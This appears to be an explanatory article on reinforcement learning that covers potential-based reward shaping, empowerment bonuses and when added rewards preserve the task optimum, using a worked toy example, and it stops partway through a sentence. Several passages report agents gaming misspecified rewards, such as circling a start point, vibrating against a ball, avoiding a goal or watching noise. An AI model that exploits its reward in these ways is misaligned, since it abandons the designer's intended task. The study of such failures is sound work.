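# Intrinsic rewards and the task optimum: potential-based reward shaping and the bias of empowerment terms

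## Task reward, intrinsic reward and empowerment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer writes a *task reward* to define what the agent is supposed to achieve, such as points in a game or a reward when a robot arm sets a part in place. Many designers add an *intrinsic reward*, computed from the agent's own situation or experience rather than from the task. It may give the agent reward for reaching unfamiliar states, or for having a lot of control over what happens next, which researchers call *empowerment*. Intrinsic reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do, because the behaviour with the highest total reward may no longer be the one that does the task best.

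### The decision process and its optimum

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much.

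The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. The best achievable values, V\* and Q\*, satisfy Bellman's optimality equation:

The optimal value function is V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) and the sum is over next states s′.

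A policy is optimal if, in every state, it chooses only actions that attain this maximum. Where two actions tie, several policies are optimal, so the *task optimum* is the set of policies that maximise the expected discounted sum of task reward.

The workshop is a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent starts in state S. It can go to the goal G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or enter a workshop with three benches, B1, B2 and B3, starting at B1. From any bench, the agent can stay there, move to either of the other two, or go to G. All other rewards are zero, every action is deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

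Finishing at once gives a return of 1. A stop at a bench contributes nothing to the task and only delays the reward by one step, so the return is 0.9 after one stop, 0.81 after two and 0.9ᵏ after k. An agent that never leaves the workshop gets 0. Therefore Q\*(S, finish) = 1 and Q\*(S, enter) = 0.9. At each bench, the values are also 1 for finishing and 0.9 for moving to a bench. The task optimum contains exactly one policy, which is to finish from any state.

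### Why designers add a second reward

In the workshop, even an agent that acts at random soon finds the reward. Rewards are harder to find in many real tasks. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as its example of a sparse reward. The agent moves between rooms and gets no reward until it picks up an object or reaches an exit, which takes a long and specific sequence of actions. Random exploration almost never completes such a sequence, and until it does, the agent has no evidence that one policy is better than another.

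An intrinsic reward gives the agent a learning signal when the task reward provides none. Count-based bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. Prediction-error bonuses reward it for reaching states that a learned model still predicts badly, and they shrink as the model improves. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) presents an algorithm that trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and then uses estimates of the task reward to update a separate base policy. This design keeps the two kinds of reward apart. It is simpler and more common to train one policy on their sum, but the policy that maximizes the sum may not maximize the task reward.

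Intrinsic rewards can inadvertently change the set of optimal policies, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A standard example is the "noisy TV" problem, described by Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, in which an agent rewarded for surprise neglects its task to watch a source of random noise, which never stops being surprising. Maximising an intrinsic reward also does not guarantee good exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built one simple environment in which the policies that maximise certain count-based, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain objectives all explore inefficiently. They judge a policy by how well its experience can substitute for the experience that other policies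 would have gathered. For each of these inefficient policies, another policy does at least as well in every respect and better in some.

Empowerment has a somewhat different purpose from the novelty bonuses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and observe that people say yes even when they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is meant to capture this preparedness. It identifies states worth being in once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, but it gives a highly empowered agent no reason to explore, even if the agent knows little about the wider world. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) hoped that combining empowerment with task reward would help most early in training, by drawing the agent towards states with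 many options while its policy is still poor.

### Three senses of "preserves the optimum"

The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added term, but its designer still judges it on R alone. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) separates the question of whether a solution to the altered problem also solves the original one from the question of whether the altered problem is easier to solve. A positive answer to either question implies nothing about the other. Theorists have answered the first under stated conditions, but they know much less about the second.

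Even the first question is ambiguous, because "solves the original problem" has a strict reading and two looser ones.

On the strict reading, *policy invariance* means that R + F and R have the same set of optimal policies. Forbes and colleagues split this into two conditions. Every action that is optimal without F must remain optimal with it, and every suboptimal action must remain suboptimal.

If only the condition on suboptimal actions holds, the optimal policies for R + F form a subset of the task optimum, and the added term can break ties. Suppose that S had two doors leading to G, each giving an immediate reward of 1. A tiny bonus for using the left door would make the right-door policies suboptimal, but every remaining optimal policy would still earn a task return of 1. A designer who needs one good policy loses no task return, but the agent's behaviour still changes. This matters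 particularly for empowerment, because if the term breaks ties in favour of control, the agent will acquire control wherever doing so does not reduce its task return.

The loosest reading sets a tolerance ε and requires that any policy π′ that is optimal for R + F satisfy V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε, where both values are computed from the task reward alone. In the workshop, with ε = 0.1, a policy that stops at one bench and then finishes meets the requirement because it loses exactly 0.1. A policy with two stops loses 0.19 and fails. The one-stop policy is not optimal for the task, so the loss can be small even when the added term has replaced every optimal policy with a suboptimal one. Some guarantees in the literature are of this type. For example, Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues under which, for a certain class of intrinsic rewards and any chosen ε, there is a point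 in training after which the agent's task return stays within ε of the best.

The strict sense implies the subset sense, but the two-door example shows that the converse is false. The subset sense is equivalent to zero loss in every state, so it satisfies any tolerance, but a loss within a positive ε does not guarantee the subset sense. A loss bound also depends on the scale of the task reward. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the total reward available in the workshop, but would be negligible in a task with a total reward of 1,000.

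### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, using mathematics from communication theory. Empowerment is the most information an agent could send from its current state by using its actions to encode a message for a receiver who sees only the resulting state. If different actions reliably lead to different states, the receiver can tell which action the agent took, so the agent can send a lot of information. If the agent's actions don't affect the resulting state, it can't send any.

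The definition needs two standard quantities. The entropy of a random variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ is the drop in uncertainty about S′ that comes from knowing A:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Its size depends on how often the agent uses each action. Communication engineers call the largest value, over all possible distributions of the input, the capacity of the channel. One-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from action to next state:

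E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

In a deterministic world the formula collapses to a count, as Salge and colleagues show. Each action has one certain outcome, so nothing about S′ remains uncertain once A is known, and H(S′ | A, s) = 0. What remains is to make H(S′ | s) as large as possible. With n distinct next states, entropy can be no higher than log₂ n, which it reaches when all n are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: it picks one action for each next state and gives each of those actions probability 1/n. Hence

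E(s) = log₂ n(s),

where n(s) is the number of distinct states that the agent can reach from s in one step.

The earliest demonstration of empowerment used a grid maze, in which the agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. In open ground the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the actions run into walls and have the same effect as staying, so the agent can reach only three distinct cells and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, going from one outcome to two adds a whole bit, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.014. The formula contains no reward, so a next state that completes the task counts the same as any other.

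Noise lowers empowerment. If a state has two actions and two possible next states, and each action leads to its intended state nine times in ten and to the other one otherwise, the channel capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If each action led to either state with equal probability, empowerment would be 0, because the choice of action would not affect the outcome. The same holds for any number of possible next states. Random static on a television therefore gives an empowerment-seeking agent no reward, since its actions don't control the picture. For noisy channels in general, counting the reachable states does not give the capacity, so researchers compute it with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

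For the workshop the count gives these values:

| State | Distinct next states | Best task return, V\* | Empowerment, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | B1, G | 1 | 1 bit |
| Each bench | B1, B2, B3, G | 1 | 2 bits |
| G | none, the episode is over | 0 | 0 bits |

The goal has the lowest empowerment of any state in the problem. Salge and colleagues give this as the clear case against using empowerment alone, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state the designer wants if that state is not highly empowered. Tasks that end when the agent completes them have such a goal by construction.

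Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that definitions of empowerment differ in what counts as the action. It can be the next action, a sequence of actions fixed in advance, or the choice of a whole policy that reacts to events. Definitions also differ in how many steps ahead they measure the effect, and this horizon can matter a good deal. Over two steps, an agent at S can end up at any of the three benches or at G, which makes four states and 2 bits, the same as at a bench. The benches' one-bit advantage exists only on the one-step measure.

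The designer must also choose which parts of the state to include when measuring empowerment. When Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents in Crafter, a survival game in the style of *Minecraft*, they measured only the agent's control over its inventory. If they had included health and hunger, an agent would have gained empowerment from being able to set those levels precisely, including from a skill for lowering its own health.

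### Control available and control exerted

The maximum in the definition is taken over the distributions of actions that the agent *could* use, so an agent can have great control over its future and never exercise it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the control available to an agent from the control it exerts. The paper credits this distinction to Capdepuy and notes that recent work does not always observe it. *Effective empowerment* is the control that a given policy, or set of policies, exerts from a state. *Maximal empowerment* is the largest effective empowerment that any choice of behaviour could achieve from that state. (The paper calls the latter "potential empowerment", which is awkward because "potential" already has another technical meaning in this subject.)

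Their example is a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for maximal empowerment climbs to the summit, where every trail is open to it, and has no incentive to leave. Agents trained for effective empowerment descend by different routes, and the information is in the link between the route an agent chooses and where it ends up.

The same split appears at a workshop bench, where maximal empowerment is 2 bits whatever the agent does. In the one-step case, effective empowerment is the mutual information I(A; S′ | s), with action probabilities given by the agent's own policy. It is also 2 bits if the agent picks among its four moves at random. If the agent always returns to the same bench, it is 0, because an observer who knows the policy learns nothing from seeing where the agent went. It is also 0 under the optimal policy, which always finishes at G. A reward for maximal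 empowerment therefore encourages an agent to stay at a well-connected bench, while a reward for effective empowerment encourages it to move unpredictably.

### Three ways to put empowerment into the return

A designer combining empowerment with a task reward has to decide what to add to the reward at each step. The weight β converts bits of empowerment into units of task reward, so with β = 0.1 one bit counts as much as a tenth of the reward at G.

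The most direct form is the *empowerment bonus*, in which the agent receives βE(s) at every step for being in state s and maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(R + βE(sₜ)). Ji, Levine and colleagues define their empowerment-seeking policy by this sum without the task reward. One of the two schemes of Leibfried and colleagues belongs to the same family. It computes an empowerment-seeking policy beforehand, turns the information that this policy would transmit from each state into a fixed number, and adds that number to the task reward. Although such a bonus depends on the state alone, it can change the optimal policy whenever actions influence which states the agent visits, as they do in nearly every decision problem. An appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) offers a proof that a state-only reward never alters the optimal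 policy, but the proof fails in these cases.

A second form rewards changes in empowerment. It treats βE as a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with more control and loses reward when it moves to one with less.

The remaining form drops the precomputed E(s) and builds the information measure into the objective. In the main scheme of Leibfried and colleagues, the agent receives at each step, besides the task reward,

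β log [ p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability with which its policy chose the action, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that an observer would assign to the action after seeing the next state. Averaged over the policy's actions and their outcomes, this is β times the mutual information between action and next state, so the term rewards effective empowerment where the bonus rewards the maximal kind. It also differs from the other two in its mathematics. Once the designer has fixed E(s), both the bonus and the potential difference are ordinary rewards, and the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The information term depends on the very policy that the agent is trying to optimise. The same move from the same bench earns a different amount when the agent changes how often it makes that move, and Leibfried and colleagues had to prove afresh that such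 a problem has well-defined optimal values.

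## The potential-based shaping theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because on each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

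Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theory that followed, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal gives 100, every other step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right between positions, such a step gives 2 and a step to the left still gives −1, so every round trip between two neighbouring positions earns 1. An agent that moves back and forth forever therefore earns more than one that goes to the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a version from robot soccer in which a player rewarded for getting the ball "vibrates" against it and never tries to score.

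Penalizing the agent for going back fixes this. Klassen gives the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and rewards the change in value. A step to the right still gives 2, but a step to the left now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as without the added reward.

### The theorem and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. For any potential function Φ, let the added term be

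F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then R + F and R have the same optimal policies for any task reward R and any transition probabilities. Φ does not have to be related to the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) restates the result for any function that is "bounded, but otherwise arbitrary".

The proof follows the shaping reward along a single run. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping reward over the first n steps is

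[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the next step subtracts it. The potential of every later state except the last cancels in the same way. This is a telescoping sum, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the infinite sum equals −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot affect this value because it depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose.

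The same constant therefore shifts the return of every policy:

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark values computed from R + F. In any given state, the shaping term lowers the value of all actions by the same Φ(s), so the best action remains the best and ties remain ties. This is policy invariance in the strict sense. It also satisfies the tolerance reading, because the shortfall V\*(s) − V^π(s) of every policy π stays the same. If training on R + F stops at a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best, that policy falls 0.05 short on the task as well.

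Klassen presents the original paper's argument, which uses Bellman's equation instead. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q\*, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the sum over next states, gives the Bellman equation for R + F, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of the optimal value. That equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal value function for the shaped problem.

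The telescoping sum also explains what happened to the bicycle. Without discounting, the potential differences around any closed loop add up to zero, because the agent ends at the potential it started from. A reward for progress with no penalty for retreat adds up to a positive number around a loop, so no potential function can produce it. With discounting, a cycle can generate shaping reward, and Bahrpeyma warns against the common statement that it doesn't. One circuit of n steps from s₀ back to s₀ gives (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is opposite in sign to Φ(s₀). If Φ equals −1 in every state and γ is 0.9, each step gives the agent 0.1, including each step of a loop. The agent still gains nothing by looping, because it would collect the same discounted total of 1 on any other path.

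### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, if F does not have the potential form, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy optimal for R + F is optimal for R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces this statement in an appendix. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) follows the original proof in a more general setting and outlines its strategy, which is to use the gap between F and a potential difference to build a problem in which the shaped and unshaped returns favour different actions.

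If F depends on the action as well as the two states, it can change which action is optimal. Suppose that, for the same move from s to s′, F gives Δ more for action a than for action b. Let both actions lead from s to s′ with certainty, and let the task reward be Δ/2 for b and zero for everything else. Then b is better by Δ/2 under the task reward alone, but adding F makes a better by Δ/2.

If F depends only on the two states, the construction needs a reference state z in which the agent stays for ever once it arrives. Write W(s) for the discounted total of F that the agent collects if it goes from s straight to z and remains there. A potential-based term would make this total equal to −Φ(s), so the only candidate worth testing is Φ(s) = −W(s). By construction it reproduces F on every move into z. If F is not potential-based, the candidate must fail on some other move, say from x to y, by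 an amount

D = F(x, y) − [γΦ(y) − Φ(x)], which is not zero.

Now give the agent two actions at x. One leads directly to z, and the other leads to y, from which every action leads to z. The direct route collects W(x) = −Φ(x) in added reward. The detour collects F(x, y) + γW(y) = F(x, y) − γΦ(y), which is D more. If D is positive, set a task reward of D/2 on the direct move and zero elsewhere. The direct route is then the only optimal one for the task, but the detour is better by D/2 under R + F. If D is negative, put a task reward of |D|/2 on the move to y, and the preference flips the other way. (Moves out of z, or from a state to itself, need a slightly different layout but no new idea.)

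The workshop has this shape, with G as z. Suppose the term is 0.05 for the move from S into the workshop and zero for every other move. Because it is zero for moves into G, the candidate potential is zero everywhere and D is 0.05. With the current reward of 1 at G, the term doesn't change the optimum, since finishing at once returns 1 and one stop returns 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. If the reward at G were 0.4, the optimum would change, because finishing at once would return 0.4 and one stop would return 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41.

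So the converse does not imply that every non-potential-based term distorts every task. Ng and colleagues say that such terms may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. Which terms a designer can safely add therefore depends on what can be assumed about that process.

### Invariance when the dynamics are fixed

Many designers know the environment the agent will act in, or at least train it in a single one, while the task may vary. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies when the transition probabilities are fixed. They mainly wanted to find out how much an observer can infer about a reward function from behaviour, but the same mathematics applies to designing rewards.

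For one given task reward R, they show that a new reward R′ has the same optimal policies exactly when some function Ψ on states satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. Ψ is the optimal value function for R′, so the condition amounts to Bellman's equation with the right set of winning actions. It leaves a lot of room. The door bonus of 0.05 satisfies it in the workshop, because suboptimal actions may gain value as long as they do not catch up.

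If the designer wants one term that is safe for *every* task reward in this environment, most of that room disappears. The term must then be safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. In that case every action is optimal, so the inequality has to hold with equality for all of them. Putting R′ = F and Φ = −Ψ gives

Σ P(s′ | s, a) F(s, a, s′) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping term needs to have the potential form only on average over next states. This is also enough, because the expected return depends on the reward for each state and action only through that average.

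The designer has more freedom than under the original theorem in how to spread the reward over chance outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a term that adds 1 for one state and subtracts 1 for the other does not change the expected return. The term still fails the original test, because its average would not be zero under other probabilities. In a deterministic problem such as the workshop, each action has a single outcome, so the average is just the term's value for that outcome and the designer has no extra freedom.

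This freedom is risky if the dynamics might change. If the two outcomes in the example became 60 and 40 per cent likely, the term would add 0.2 to the value of the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that any reward function can be rearranged over next states without changing its average for any state and action in the training environment. In a second environment, the same rearrangement can give the average any chosen value for every state and action where the two environments' transition probabilities differ. An ordinary potential-based term leaves the optimal policies unchanged even when the dynamics change, because the proof doesn't use the transition probabilities.

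*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) covers an intermediate case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Potential shaping is still the only additive term that is safe for every task reward if the transition graph has what the paper calls distinguishing actions. This means that if a state has two possible successors, the agent has different actions that can lead to them. On such graphs, ruling out jumps between distant parts of the state space does not widen the choice of safe terms.

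Whether a bonus changes the optimal policy also depends on the kind of optimum. Some algorithms train an agent to choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their values, for instance by maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and colleagues find that such policies stay the same only under potential shaping and rearrangement of reward over next states. In the workshop, the door bonus would alter these policies without changing the best action, because it narrows the gap in value between entering and finishing from 0.1 to 0.05.

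### Empowerment as a potential in the workshop

Setting Φ = βE applies the theorem to empowerment. In the workshop, Φ is then β at S, 2β at each bench and 0 at G. The zero at G matters because the episode ends there.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to G | 1 | −β |
| S to B1 | 0 | 0.9 × 2β − β = 0.8β |
| Bench to the same or another bench | 0 | 0.9 × 2β − 2β = −0.2β |
| Bench to G | 1 | −2β |

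Finishing at once returns 1 − β. Stopping once at a bench before finishing returns 0.8β + 0.9(1 − 2β) = 0.9 − β. An agent that never leaves the workshop gains 0.8β on entry and then loses 0.2β at every later step. Those losses have a discounted sum of 1.8β, so its return is −β. Without shaping, the three returns are 1, 0.9 and 0. Shaping lowers each by β, the potential of the starting state, so their order is the same for every β. At a bench, finishing is worth 1 − 2β and moving to a bench is worth 0.9 − 2β, so the gap is still 0.1.

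The guarantee applies to the whole return, not just the next reward. With β = 10, entering the workshop gives an immediate reward of 8, while finishing gives 1 − 10 = −9. The agent later receives −19 when it moves from a bench to G, so the detour returns −9.1 over the whole run, against −9 for finishing at once. An agent that looks only one step ahead would enter the workshop for any β above about 0.56. A learning agent that has not yet experienced the penalty for leaving is in much the same position, so a large β can greatly affect its early behaviour without changing the best policy.

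### Shaping as a first guess

Shaping can still change how quickly the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives the clearest account of how. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After action a takes the agent from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves the entry for (s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over actions a′.

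Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its table entries for a state s starts higher by Φ(s). He proved by induction that, given the same experiences, both learners make the same changes to their tables. If their changes have matched so far, the unshaped learner's best entry at s′ is higher by Φ(s′), and its entry for (s, a) is higher by Φ(s). Before the shaping reward is added, the unshaped learner's error (target minus estimate) is therefore larger by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The shaping reward adds this same amount to the other learner's error, so their next changes also match.

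The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Almost all the rules that reinforcement learning agents use to pick actions depend only on differences between a state's entries, so with these rules the two learners behave identically. The equivalence also holds for Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used, and for other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. It does not extend to potentials that change during training.

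With Φ = βE and a table that starts at zero, the agent therefore behaves as if it initially guessed that each bit of empowerment will bring β in future task reward. At S, the guess is β for both actions, and at a bench it is 2β for all four. The agent then corrects this guess from experience.

A bad initial guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent must reach a goal, and its initial estimates lie below the true values, the time to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high keep the growth polynomial. He concluded that for problems with a table of discrete states, one should put the potential into the initial estimates. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, whose initial outputs are much harder to set state by state, so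 a shaping reward remains the practical way to supply the guess.

### Choosing and scaling the potential

The natural choice of potential is Φ = V\*. The optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is then zero, and Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. In the workshop, finishing from S gives 1 − 1 = 0 and entering gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent can pick the right action from the immediate reward alone. Parr notes that value iteration, which computes optimal values by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly, converges in a single pass if its estimates start at zero.

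A designer who knew V\* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an approximation. Ng and colleagues tested such approximations on a square grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of -1. They reasoned that a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 units of progress, so they estimated V\* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate. In a harder grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected.

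Empowerment is a rather poor approximation to V\* in the workshop. V\* is 1 at both S and the benches, while empowerment doubles between them. Whether empowerment does better elsewhere depends on whether the states where the agent has the most control are also those from which it can get the most reward, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V\*. When its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, it did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of zero, it converged quickly but took much longer to settle, and slightly pessimistic initial estimates removed that delay. The initial estimates matter because the agent judges an action by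 whether trying it raised or lowered its estimate. If estimates start too high, trying any action lowers its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start far too low, trying even a poor action raises its estimate, so the agent keeps repeating it.

They derive a limit on the scale of Φ from this. In a task that gives 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, with initial estimates of zero, Φ should lie between 0 and 1 in any state from which the episode can end. If Φ is above 1 there, the agent's first arrival at the goal yields a negative reward, and if Φ is below 0, even a wrong ending yields a positive one. For Φ = βE in the workshop, the largest potential is 2β, so β should stay below 0.5. With β = 1, the agent receives 1 − 2 = −1 the first time it finishes from a bench, and its estimate for finishing drops. Moving between benches yields only −0.2 a step, so the agent will tend to wander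 among them until its estimates for moving have also fallen below −1. It does eventually learn to finish, so the excessive weight lengthens training but doesn't change the task optimum.

Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential by a constant without changing its scale. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every non-terminal state raises the reward for every move between non-terminal states by b, and a suitable b cancels the mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so moves into them don't get the same correction. Early in training, all terminal states may therefore look very attractive or very unattractive, whether or not they are the right ones. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

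They also show that a smoothly varying potential inevitably gives some misleading signals. If Φ is positive, a move that increases Φ by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, that is any increase of less than about 11 per cent. Empowerment is prone to this because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A move from a state with six distinct next states to one with seven gives the agent more control and raises its empowerment from 2.58 to 2.81 bits, but the shaping reward is 0.9 × 2.81β − 2.58β, or about −0.06β.

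Lidayan and colleagues found a related difficulty in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The task reward is −1 per step, for up to 200 steps. When they added the car's displacement from the valley floor as a plain reward, the agent learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the added reward. Using the same displacement as a potential preserved the optimum, but the agent learned no faster than without shaping. They suggest this is because the car receives larger penalties for rolling back the further it has climbed, even though rolling back is part of the solution. A potential based on the greatest displacement so far in training did speed up learning, but it depends on the agent's history and not just on its current state.

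## Conditions under which the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on the shaping terms cancelling in a telescoping sum, so that only −Φ(s₀) remains over an endless run. Many practical set-ups break this cancellation, for instance when episodes end, the designer leaves out the discount factor, or the potential changes as the agent learns. The sum then includes a term that depends on the agent's actions, and this term can change the task optimum if β is large enough.

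### Episodes that end

If an episode stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) from the telescoping sum stays in the return, and the agent's actions influence which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The good state has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad state has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for moving to the good state and 1,000γ for moving to the bad one, so it prefers the bad one for any γ above about 0.1.

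This problem does not arise in the workshop as long as episodes end only at G, where the potential is zero. But suppose the designer cuts every episode off after two steps and leaves the benches' potential at 2β. An agent that enters the workshop and stays at the bench earns no task reward. Its shaping rewards are 0.8β and then −0.2β, so its return is 0.8β − 0.18β = 0.62β. Finishing at once still returns 1 − β. Staying is therefore better when the leftover term, 0.9² × 2β = 1.62β, exceeds 1, which happens when β is above about 0.62.

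Longer episodes help because discounting shrinks the leftover term. With a cut-off after 10 steps, staying has the higher return only for β above 1.43, and after 50 steps only for β above 97. This protection is weak when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, the threshold is only 0.83.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. A bench therefore keeps its potential of 2β unless the episode ends there. In the two-step example, the final shaping reward becomes −2β instead of −0.2β. Staying then returns 0.8β − 1.8β = −β, which is its task return of zero minus the usual Φ(S).

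Paying no shaping reward on the last move doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return instead of the final state's. Grześ had proposed this rule in earlier work for moves into a goal, and his 2017 paper explains why it fails. In the workshop, the rule makes the problem much worse. Finishing at once returns 1, while stopping at a bench first returns 0.8β + 0.9, so the detour returns more for any β above 0.125.

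A nonzero terminal potential does not change the optimal policy if it adds the same amount to the return under every policy. Grześ shows that, without discounting, this holds for any constant shared by all terminal states. With discounting, the amount also depends on when the episode ends. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every potential in the workshop, including the one at G. Ignoring the constant −Φ(S), a run with k stops then returns 0.9ᵏ(1 − 0.9 × 2) = −0.8 × 0.9ᵏ. Each further stop brings this closer to zero, so the agent does best by never finishing.

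The potential should be zero at terminal states because learning algorithms assign those states a value of zero. The theorem gives a state the shaped value V(s) − Φ(s), which is zero at a terminal state only if Φ is zero there. Some algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption instead, and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing from the last state, sₙ. That estimate already includes −Φ(sₙ), so the potential should keep its usual value at sₙ.

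Potential left over at the end of an episode can also create new equilibria in games between several agents. Grześ gives the example of a two-player game that lasts two steps and ends with a shared reward of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, rational players avoid −10 because one of them can always do better by changing its first move. If the state worth −10 has a large enough potential and all others have zero, going there becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

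### A missing discount factor

Designers sometimes reward the plain gain in empowerment, βE(s′) − βE(s), instead of γβE(s′) − βE(s). Without discounting the two are identical, and in Klassen's line of four positions the plain difference was the correct reward. With discounting, they differ by (1 − γ)Φ(s′):

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping and adds up to −Φ(s₀). Over a whole run, the plain gain therefore adds up to

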